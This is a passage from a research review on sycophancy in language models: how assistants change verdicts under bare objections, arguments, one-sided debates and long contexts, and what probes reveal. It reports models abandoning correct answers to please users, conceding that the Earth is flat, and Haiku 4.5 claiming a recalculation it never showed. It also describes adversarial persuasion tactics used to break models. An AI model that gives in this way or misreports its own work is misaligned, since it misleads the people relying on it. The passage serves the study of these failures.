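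At the other extreme, Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts even on its near-boundary stories, and GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in only two of 24,000 replays, both after "Are you sure?". A firm opinion would produce this result, but so would a tendency to disregard objections that give no reason, whatever the verdict.

A further check separates the two explanations a little. On stories where a model's first answers had split, Huang and Zhang copied its less common answer into the conversation and had the user state the model's usual answer as their own view. This raised the rate of switching back to the usual answer by 33 to 77 points in nine of the ten models. It had no detectable effect on Opus 5, even when the user's opinion matched the model's usual answer.

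The same check shows that some flips have little to do with deference. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned about 39% of their less common answers even when the user agreed. They mostly returned to the verdict they usually give in a fresh conversation.

### Correcting a mistake and giving in

Huang and Zhang also tested six models on a task with correct answers. A small program starts two counters at 60 and 10 and updates them by fixed rules. The model has to predict whether the first counter will be above or below a given number after, for example, 54 rounds. Since there are only two possible answers, every flip either corrects a mistake or creates one.

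Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to pushback largely by redoing the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its replies contained visible working, which Huang and Zhang define as at least three written intermediate values. After four of the six polite objections, 70% to 91% of replies did, and about 85% to 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. The model reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after the "fairly confident" line and by 65 after "I don't think your answer is right".

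Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any working. After a user confidently stated the opposite answer, 98% of its replies that showed no working changed the answer, and it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had correctly answered that the counter would end below 93.5. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a final value of 94, which reversed its answer. The true value was 87. When asked "Are you sure?" instead, the model abandoned wrong answers 17.5 points more often than right ones.

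Pushback made Sonnet 4.6 more accurate and often made Haiku 4.5 less accurate. A single rate of how often the models changed their answers would hide this difference and treat both as yielding to the user. Measuring the working a model writes down has a limit, because the model may calculate something without writing it down. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, and all the problems came from a single kind of program.

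Behaviour on this task doesn't carry over reliably to moral verdicts. GPT-5-mini, whose stated opinions moved most on the stories, barely moved on the arithmetic, a difference of 61 points on near-boundary questions. It may yield mainly when it can't check its answer, but that is only one possible explanation, and Haiku 4.5 yielded far more on the arithmetic than on the stories.

### How much room the model has to reply

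A model that must reply in a few words has little chance to re-examine its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested this with four small open models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and school science. After each answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could reply at length before giving its final choice.

When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on academic subjects and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. After the challenge, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points under the shorter limit, a change small enough to be chance, and rose by 5.7 points under the longer one. On the science questions, it abandoned 3.6% of its right answers under both limits, but the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 21.3% under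 the shorter limit to 49.6% under the longer one.

Whether a challenge raises accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is the starting accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive when *a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies on academic subjects, the threshold is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. Its starting accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. A model with the same habits and a starting accuracy of 90% would have lost about eight points.

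Lee concludes that short replies hide self-correction, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the challenge. The models gave their first answers with no reasoning and could reason only afterwards. They might have corrected many of the same mistakes if the user had just asked for an explanation, and Lee reports no control testing this.

The models still gave in when they could write long replies. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. OLMo 2 opened 80% of its long replies on academic subjects with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. When Lee made OLMo 2 answer immediately, it never changed its answer, so the answer format alone could make it look completely stable.

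### Seeing its own earlier answer

In an ordinary conversation, a model answering an objection can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the effect of seeing it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by asking which of two latitudes was right for a given city. After the model chose, a message told it what another language model, which was fictitious, had answered and how accurate that model was. The first answer remained visible in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

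Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the other model disagreed, the rates were 39% and 85%. Seeing the answer had this effect only when it was presented as Gemma's own. When the researchers attributed it to a different model, Gemma changed it 33% of the time, about the same as when it was hidden. In a separate test, Gemma usually rejected a visible answer that was obviously false, so it was not just copying what it saw.

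Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how far the other model's answer should have lowered Gemma's confidence. If Gemma's first answer has probability *p* of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability *r* picks the other option, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, the formula gives 0.63, so Gemma should become less confident but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the formula prescribes. In this example, that would take it to about 0.37 and reverse the choice. Supporting advice raised Gemma's confidence by 1.1 times the prescribed amount.

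The clearest error involved an adviser with an accuracy of 50%. On a question with two options, this is no better than chance, so the advice should have had no effect. But when the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

In the 2026 version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues describe two competing biases, one towards keeping a visible earlier answer and one towards overreacting to contradiction. Together, these explain why the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. Sycophancy alone fits less well, because a model biased towards agreeing should also have overreacted to support. However, advice with a stated accuracy is evidence, unlike a user's bare objection. The models in the 2025 version are also older than those Huang and Zhang tested.

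Seeing a justification as well as their answer made models only slightly more resistant to being challenged. Huang and Zhang compared conversations that contained only the model's verdict with ones that also contained a justification written by the same model. Across nine models, the justification reduced the effect of the "fairly confident" line by 3 points, or by 6 points among the five models on which the line had a substantial effect. Text of similar length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument produced much of the same reduction. A person's reasons for a moral verdict should support it better than an empty claim to have thought hard, so this is some evidence that the justifications were not why the models kept their verdicts.

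Reasons mattered more on the arithmetic task, at least for Sonnet 4.6. When the conversation contained a complete and correct calculation, objections flipped the model's right answers only 4 to 6 points more often than the control. When it contained only the final value and the verdict, the difference was 17 to 32 points. A calculation with a deliberate error also made the model less likely to abandon the wrong answer it supported, although the model still corrected 57% of those answers when the user said the answer wasn't right. On a new set of problems, the benefit of the correct calculation was too uncertain to confirm.

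### When neither verdict is correct

Opinion questions have no agreed answer to score changes against. For a set of survey questions from around the world, He and colleagues therefore counted each model's first answer as correct. The score then starts at 100%, and the first change can only lower it. A model that reconsidered for a good reason, or returned to its usual view after an unusual first answer, would appear to have got worse.

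Comparing with a control avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that the first answer was better. It can show that the objection caused a reversal, but not why. The model may have given in, or the objection may have led it to consider something it had missed, such as the chance that the water in the wound story was dirty. A new and relevant consideration in the second reply makes the latter more plausible, but Haiku 4.5's imaginary recalculation is a reason not to rely on the assistant's own account of what it did.

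Testers also can't calculate how far a moral verdict ought to move. The formula that Kumaran and colleagues used requires knowing how often the adviser is right, and nobody can supply that figure for a user's moral judgment. But some patterns are hard to defend whatever the right verdict is, such as Haiku 4.5 moving more for a hesitant user than for a certain one, or two equivalent objections having very different effects.

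Testers can also start the assistant from each verdict in turn and have the user object both times. If the assistant adopts the user's verdict both times, its final answer depends on the user and reveals little about any view of its own. If it switches easily from "wrong" to "acceptable" but resists the reverse, it probably leans towards "acceptable", even though it sometimes gives in.

The reversal may also be only verbal. A tester can check this by continuing the conversation. Suppose the assistant has just agreed that it was wrong to pour water on the wound, and the user then asks how to clean a cut. If the assistant recommends rinsing the cut with clean water, it has changed its verdict but not its advice.

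## Arguing with the assistant over several turns

An argument, unlike a bare objection, may justify a new answer. Long conversations complicate the test, because the user usually argues for one side throughout and only the assistant argues for the other. To judge whether the assistant updated or merely gave in, a tester needs some idea of how much the argument should have changed its answer.

### How far one side of a case should move a listener

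For claims that are true or false, Bayes' theorem gives a standard. Suppose an assistant gives a 40% probability to the claim that making buses free reduces car traffic. A user then describes a city where traffic fell after buses became free. Call the claim *X* and this evidence *E*. Suppose traffic falls in 60% of such cities if the claim is true, and in 30% if it is false, since traffic can fall for other reasons. The new probability should be

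P(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*)P(not *X*)]

= (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The assistant should therefore go from leaning against the claim to leaning slightly towards it. If it jumped to 95%, it would have overreacted.

Suppose that, in a separate conversation, another user describes a city where traffic did not fall. The same calculation lowers the assistant's confidence in the claim from 40% to 28%. The assistant would then favour the claim with one user and reject it with the other, without any tendency to please either. Agreeing with both sides is therefore not enough to show sycophancy.

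But the calculation treats each city as a random example, and people arguing a case choose examples that help it. Suppose ten cities have made buses free, and the user would have mentioned any one where traffic fell. The chance that traffic fell in at least one of them is more than 99.9% if the claim is true and about 97% if it is false, so the example raises the assistant's probability only from 40% to 41%. For the same reason, an example from the user on the other side should barely change the assistant's probability.

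An assistant should also move little when it already knows the argument. Most arguments about abortion or taxes appear many times in a model's training text, so its first answer should already take them into account. (Bayes' theorem is less help with arguments that contain no new facts, such as pointing out that two of the assistant's views conflict.)

### Separating the reasons from the person who gives them

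Testers can separate updating from sycophancy in several ways.

| What the tester does | Expected result if the assistant is updating | Expected result if it is being sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Argues each side in a separate conversation | It moves modestly towards each side | It ends up on the user's side both times |
| Keeps the speaker and varies the quality of the argument | Better arguments move it further | Poor arguments work almost as well |
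| Presents the same argument without a user behind it | It moves about as far | It moves less |
| Compares the shift with Bayes' theorem | The shift is about the right size | The shift towards the user is too large |

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, factual questions along with a plausible wrong answer. They attributed the wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, or a credible source such as an expert or a reference work. The models changed their answers far more often for credible sources than for users, and a source had more influence when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

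This pattern fits updating better than simply trying to please the user. Some sycophancy may remain, since an unsupported claim changed more answers when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. The researchers tested for sycophancy more directly by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, but in both cases they also told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced any sycophancy.

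In the same study, models that resisted users also tended to resist credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Some of Opus 5's resistance may therefore be a general reluctance to change its answers, or greater confidence in them, rather than skill at recognising bad reasons.

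The two behaviours also seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models then deferred less, but they also fixed fewer of their mistakes when credible sources corrected them. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same weights supported excessive validation of users' moral views, so these results may not apply to opinions.

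In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability that an action was moral, given some new detail about the situation. They then asked again, adding that either a named third party or the user believed it was moral. A model that treated an opinion purely as evidence should give it about the same weight whoever held it. All six models in their main results moved further when the opinion was the user's. That extra movement alone would take an estimate of 50% to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 76% for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B.

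They also used Bayes' theorem in a way that doesn't require a correct moral answer. Each model estimated how likely the new detail would be if the action were moral and if it were not. From these estimates and the model's starting probability, the researchers calculated the probability it should have reached. When a model had already overreacted to the detail, the user's opinion usually pushed it further from that figure. When it had underreacted, the opinion usually pushed it closer, but by accident. The calculation gives the user's opinion no weight, so it counts even a small, reasonable adjustment in response to it as an error.

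Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B to give estimates closer to those that Bayes' theorem prescribed. Two training methods reduced its total movement towards the user's opinion, measured in log odds, from 1.16 to 0.78 with the first and 0.70 with the second. But with the first method, its movement towards a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had apparently learned to treat the two sources more alike rather than to ignore unsupported opinions. When the researchers averaged repeated estimates instead, the first method increased the total movement towards the user from 0.51 to 0.77.

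Models can also be swayed by opinions that contain no information. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same material, saw one another's verdicts, and judged again. Leaving out ties, 96% of the changes were towards the majority of the other judges. When random noise replaced the others' opinions, every judge changed its verdict at least as often. However, the random opinions may have disagreed with each judge more often than the real ones did, which would have given it more occasions to change.

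### Debating 38 topics from both sides

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of arguing both sides in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. They tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims about political values, established science, philosophy and Brazil's economy, such as "Abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil". Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported the claim, opposed it or was undecided, and improvised the user's side of each five-turn conversation.

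The researchers ran every combination in two ways. In one, the user asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed harder each turn. In the other, the user debated the topic without ever asking what the assistant thought. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then classified the assistant's last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage.

An assistant *mirrored* the user on a topic if it agreed with the supporter and disagreed with the opponent. It held a *position* if at least two of its three verdicts were on one side and none was on the other. The table shows the share of topics in each category for six of the assistants.

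| Assistant | Position, when asked | Mirroring, when asked | Position, in debate | Mirroring, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 55% | 32% | 61% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 24% | 55% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 55% | 21% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 21% | 11% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 34% | 3% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 | 40% | 50% | 18% | 79% |

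The median rate of mirroring rose from 50% to 79%, a factor of about 1.6. The paper's abstract describes a two- to threefold increase, but only one of the 13 assistants, Llama 4 Maverick, had an increase in that range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose about fourfold, and Kimi K2's fell.

The results are noisy, since the verdict differed in 21% of cases when the researchers ran the same conversation twice. But if the user's stance had no effect, assistants would oppose both users about as often as they agreed with both. In 12 of the 13 assistants, agreement with both was far more common, so chance can't explain much of the mirroring. The exception was Haiku 4.5, which in debate argued against both users on 21% of topics and agreed with both on only 8%. Its stated opinions still depended on the user, but it tended to disagree with users rather than flatter them.

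How often the assistants mirrored the user depended heavily on the topic. When users asked for an opinion, nearly all the assistants consistently affirmed that the Earth is round, that humans are changing the climate and that homeopathy doesn't work, but most already mirrored the user on euthanasia, restrictions on online betting and veganism. In debate, mirroring extended to most of the contested political and economic topics, and some assistants also conceded to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 held their positions on most of the scientific claims.

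The scoring may explain part of the increase in debate. When the user had asked for an opinion, the judge could look for one, but in debate it had to infer the assistant's position from whether the assistant conceded, resisted or stayed balanced. In one conversation, Opus 4.6 told a user who supported decriminalising abortion that they had built a strong case and that it would stop playing devil's advocate. The judge counted this as agreement, which seems fair here, but an assistant can also praise an argument, or accept several of its points, without accepting the conclusion.

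The researchers also had the judge classify every turn in a sample of 300 conversations. When users asked for an opinion, the share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the fifth and last, while in debate it rose from 41% to 78%. The assistants conceded sooner in debate, but the difference was small by the end. Weaker models may concede almost immediately. In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), 82.5% of a small Llama model's changes in stated belief came at the first persuasive message. Asking models to report their confidence made them give way sooner, although the researchers had expected it to make them firmer.

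### Better and worse arguers

Nogueira and colleagues also varied the quality of the arguments while keeping the speaker an ordinary user. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, each play the user in debates with the same assistants.

| Model playing the user | Won over an assistant that had been neutral | Reversed an assistant that had taken a side |
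|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 59% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77% | 59% |

The gap between the best and worst arguer was 12 points when the assistant already had a view and 6 points when it did not. The researchers conclude that strong arguments matter mainly in the first case, but each figure rests on only 110 to 200 conversations, so the difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer that assistants were harder to persuade once they had taken a side, though often not much harder, since even the weakest arguer reversed them more than half the time.

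Some of these reversals would have happened without any argument. The researchers took each assistant's starting view from a single conversation with an undecided user, and repeating that conversation might have produced a different verdict. A matched control would have shown how often verdicts changed without argument. Frequent reversals are not inevitable, since Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 changed sides in only 6% to 27% of these debates, whichever model played the user.

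### Does conceding to both sides show that there is no view?

An assistant that concedes to both sides may have no view, or it may be responding reasonably to one-sided evidence. The Bayes example shows that the second explanation is possible. This explanation is most plausible for topics like a wealth tax, where informed people disagree and a listener might start near the middle.

However, the assistants had good reasons not to move far, since the arguments were one-sided and mostly familiar. The evidence on vaccines and evolution is so strong that five messages from a stranger should hardly change an assistant's view. Openness to evidence also doesn't easily explain why weaker arguers persuaded neutral assistants nearly as well as stronger ones did.

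When the user was undecided and explored both sides, the assistants took a side in 438 of 494 cases, so the mirroring doesn't show that they had no leanings. Many of them apparently had a leaning that they expressed when nobody pushed them toward a side but abandoned when a determined user did. The undecided user also pressed them to weigh the two sides, though, so they may have formed some of the 438 answers on the spot.

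A useful follow-up would give the assistant both users' arguments in one conversation, then repeat the test with the order reversed. If it reached the same verdict both times, it would have a stable way of weighing the topic, even though hearing only one side could lead it either way. If it sided with whichever argument came last, the mirroring would be much harder to defend.

The study's totals can also make an assistant look steadier than it is. Opus 4.6 held positions on 55% of topics in both kinds of conversation, but its classification changed between them on 17 of the 38 topics. Haiku 4.5's changed on 28. Without a repeat of the whole test, it is unclear how much of this was noise. If each verdict has a 79% chance of coming out the same on a repeat, all three verdicts on a topic will stay the same only about half the time, although many of the changed verdicts would not change the topic's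 classification.

A model that resists arguments can still give way to bare disagreement. Haiku 4.5 mirrored users least in these debates, but in Huang and Zhang's tests it often gave way when users disagreed without giving reasons. Different topics and languages may explain some of this difference, but one test clearly can't replace the other.

### Facing its own counterarguments

Researchers can also present an argument without attributing it to the user. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. Each model then answered the question in a new conversation. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument it had written, described only as reasoning that supported another choice, and asked again.

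The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Qwen3.5-35B gave up the fewest, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave up almost all of its answers. No user had expressed disagreement, so a desire to please can explain at most a small part of this. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten made little difference on average. When the models faced arguments written by the others, the model being challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in flip rates, compared with 12% for the model that wrote the argument.

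All seven models flipped more often when told that they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session. The flip rate rose by seven points on average and by 19 for the most affected model. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma kept a visible answer more often when the answer was presented as its own. The models gave the argument more weight than it deserved, because the message didn't mention that the researchers had ordered the model to defend a wrong answer. If the model had reached a different answer by reasoning freely, that would have been some evidence against its current one.

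Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in a subject called moral disputes. The moral questions have official answers, and many ask what a particular philosopher argued, so they test knowledge as well as judgment, and the 81% doesn't measure the fragility of moral opinions alone. Models can also check their arithmetic, whereas a plausible case for another reading of a philosopher is hard to refute from memory.

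Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, which would probably have helped models find the flaws in the arguments. They tested only arguments for wrong answers, so a low flip rate could mean that a model judges arguments well or that it would resist good ones too. They also didn't measure how often models changed their answers when asked again, or when told without an argument that another choice might be right.

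### Pressing on claims that hardly anyone disputes

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five claims that are much more secure than an opinion on a wealth tax: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. They count a belief as core when many other beliefs depend on it, and they expect a core belief to survive even arguments the believer can't answer.

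They used *adversarial dialogue trees*, in which the user chooses among several lines of attack based on the model's replies. The user can challenge the model's right to claim knowledge on the grounds that it only learned patterns from data it cannot check. The user can also appeal to trust or friendship with the model, exploit small concessions it has already made, or criticise its way of arguing ("concede, equalize, exit"). None of these attacks provides evidence about the Earth, the Moon or arithmetic.

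The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. The older models gave way after about three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to move all of them. When asked to take a risk and accept that the Earth was flat, DeepSeek Reasoner replied that it was putting its training data down, and then stated that the Earth was flat. Some of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected these appeals and pointed out the manipulation. Moving them took longer philosophical arguments and attacks on their way of arguing, but in the latest version of the study the researchers eventually moved every model.

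This result is weaker than it may sound. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment in any of five runs, and the paper doesn't report how often each model did so. The researchers developed their prompts by trial and error until the models gave way, so the results show that such prompts exist, not that an ordinary user would find them. They also didn't test people in the same conversations. A person worn down by an argument about scepticism might also concede that they can't prove the earth is round, yet go on acting as if it is.

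Some of the models may have been pretending to agree. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies and told the models not to merely humour the user, but they acknowledge that a model could still have been pretending without saying so. In a supplement to an earlier version, Sokol and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro stating that evolution was false. When the user demanded that it repeat this without caveats, it refused and said that its earlier replies had been an attempt to fit the user's framework. It returned to its original view without new evidence, which looks more like the end of a pretence than a change of mind.

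The same supplement reports that three newer models, including GPT-5.2, resisted on all five claims. The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality through its system prompt and argued with it about the Moon landings. After extended pressure, it said it had no justified estimate of whether the landings had happened and would say 50% if forced to give a number. The researchers took this as a sign that its earlier resistance was a setting that a persona could switch off, not part of a stable view of the world.

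That conclusion goes too far. The test covered one model and one claim, and the researchers report no run in which only the persona changed. In the latest version, which leaves this test out, GPT-5.2 also gave way eventually without a friendly persona, so the persona may not have been needed. At most, the result suggests that instructions about personality can affect how firmly an assistant defends a fact. (Whether the lack of core beliefs would rule out beliefs altogether is a separate philosophical question.)

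### Drift without a challenge

An assistant's stated opinions can also change when nobody is arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), six models chose between opposing statements on 51 political questions about issues such as gun control and abortion access. They then read up to 80,000 words by or about a conservative or progressive figure, or researched the figure online, and answered again.

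After reading, the share of changed answers ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. After research, it was only 1.7% to 10.8%, perhaps because the research tool worked from short excerpts and summaries. The paper's best-known figure, a 54.7% change for GPT-5, comes from a different test, in which another model argued against GPT-5. With conservative texts, answers tended to change more as the models read more, while with progressive texts most changes came early.

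The main results have no control in which the models answered twice without reading anything. In the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, newer models changed their answers 13% of the time when only the order of the options changed. The questions and models were different, but this suggests that many of the smaller shifts could be chance. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4% of its answers after reading, but its net movement towards the politics of the text was only about 4.5 percentage points, so many of its changes must have gone the other way, as random changes would.

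Grok 4's shift is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't seem to depend on particular arguments. On a smaller set of conservative texts and questions, it changed 90% of its answers. When Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, it still changed 90%. If Grok 4 were responding to the reasons in the texts, it should have changed fewer answers without the most relevant sentences, unless the remaining ones contained enough of the argument.

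They suggest that the general character of the text causes the shift. Tens of thousands of words in one political voice may simply make a reply in that voice more likely. Geng and colleagues tested the models immediately after they read the text and did not check whether later conversation reversed the change.

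## Checking what the assistant represents and does

When an assistant withdraws its first answer under pushback, the network may still represent that answer. Researchers can check for this by examining the network's internal activity and by seeing whether the assistant acts as if its statement were true.

### Probes and interventions

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers. To look for beliefs, they run many sentences through the model, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", record the activations, and label each set "true" or "false". The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

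*s* = σ(*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ)

Here the *h*s are the activations and the *v*s are the weights the probe learns. The probe never receives the sentence, so if it sorts new sentences correctly, the activations must contain something that separates the true ones from the false ones.

But the model may not use that information. An *intervention* tests whether it does by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true. They changed the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true so that the activations marked it as false, then checked whether the model's answers got worse. If the answers get systematically worse, those activations were helping to produce them.

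Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What it demands | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs | A probe scores over 80% on common facts but only 40% to 60% once the set includes sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" |
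| Coherence | The readout respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" comes out true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" comes out false |
| Uniformity | The same readout works across subjects | The activations mark truth in one way for positive statements about cities and in another way for negative ones |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Researchers switch "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model's advice for a rainy day doesn't change |

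The accuracy and uniformity failures come from real experiments. The other two are illustrations, although Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that existing probes gave inconsistent results when sentences contained negatives. They leave open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable during a conversation, so a reversal after pushback doesn't by itself violate any of the four criteria.

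Opinions are harder to probe than facts because the accuracy test needs sentences whose truth is settled, which rules out claims such as "humans have free will". A researcher would have to train the probe on facts and then rely on uniformity to read opinions, and the evidence for uniformity is weak. The probe may also have learned something that merely coincides with truth in its training set, such as what most Westerners believe. It would still give the right result for the capital of France, but on a moral question it might report the common opinion instead of the model's own.

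### Does the original answer survive?

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the right answer. If Δ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer, then

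recovery = (Δ after copying − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

Suppose Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it, and 1 after copying that layer's activations. The recovery is 3/6, so copying undid half of the opinion's effect.

In Llama, which has 32 layers, recovery began to rise at around layer 12, but the model retrieved its answer only from about layer 17. The user's opinion therefore took effect before the model retrieved an answer, and changed which answer it retrieved. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a small set of early *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Adding the opinion changed what the later, answer-retrieving heads carried from the right answer to the user's.

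So the model does not seem to have settled on the right answer and then hidden it, but it could still find that answer. Switching off the early heads removed most of the sycophancy, with little loss of accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

To test bare doubt, the researchers let the model answer correctly, then had the user write, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion, compared with eight when the user rejected the answer and named another. Several of the heads specific to bare doubt still encoded the correct answer after the objection, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. Separate mechanisms might also help explain why a model's response to a stated verdict did not predict its response to a dispute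 in Huang and Zhang's tests, though the models they tested were much larger.

Here the original answer seems to remain represented inside the network while the model outputs a different one. But the correct answer was always the one the model had just given, which was still visible in the conversation, so the probes may have detected a record of that reply. A model could encode its earlier reply without still representing it as true.

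Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separates the stance an objection takes on an answer from the replacement it may offer. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. It lost 5 of those answers when the user asked again, 71 when the user called the answer wrong without offering another, and 77 when the user simply stated a wrong answer. Of its 81 wrong answers, it corrected none when asked again, 12 when told only that the answer was wrong, and 57 when the user stated the right answer.

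The 71 lost answers show that a stance alone can make the model abandon a right answer, though it doesn't point the model to a better one. Tran's conclusion that only the supplied answer, not the stance, changes the model's response is therefore true of corrections but not of these losses.

Tran also measured the same model's confidence in its current answer in four ways. The table shows the average change from the first reply to the second.

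| Signal | What it measures | User asks again | User challenges the answer and gives a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how confident it is | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Likelihood | The typical probability the model gives each token of its answer | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Probe | A readout of the activations, trained on first replies to predict whether they were right | +0.15 | −0.03 |
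| Self-check | The probability of "true" when the model has to judge its own answer | +0.01 | −0.26 |

When the user only asked again, stated confidence fell while likelihood and the probe's reading rose. If all four signals measured one underlying belief, they should move together. A researcher who used only one could report that the model had become more confident, less confident or neither.

The probe also tracked truth less reliably after pushback. When wrong answers stayed wrong after the user asked again, its readout rose by 0.38 on average, as if the answers had become more likely to be right. Tran interprets the probe as following whichever answer the model keeps. On questions left out of the probe's training, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but not reliably for four other models. Tran made no interventions, so it is unclear whether the models use what the probe detects.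 Still, the result suggests that a probe that is accurate on first replies can become less accurate after an objection. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the chance that the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one fell from 85% to 65% after the user's challenge.

The self-check gives better evidence of whether the model still represents its original answer after a challenge. In 30 cases, a challenge containing a wrong answer led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The self-check fell by 0.85 on average in these cases, so the model usually judged its new answer to be false, as one would expect if it still represented the original. But the sample is small, and the challenge also lowered the self-check by 0.17 where the answer was wrong both before and after.

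The original answer can therefore remain available, at least in small models answering questions with one right answer. Neither study tested opinions. For the wound story, a researcher could train a probe to predict the verdict a model gives in a fresh conversation, then apply it after the user objects. But the probe might follow the model's current verdict instead, as Tran's probe seems to have done.

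### Betting on a stated probability

Bets are a standard way of finding out what people believe. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this method works on language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. A bet can still show whether a model's stated probability guides a decision that ought to depend on it.

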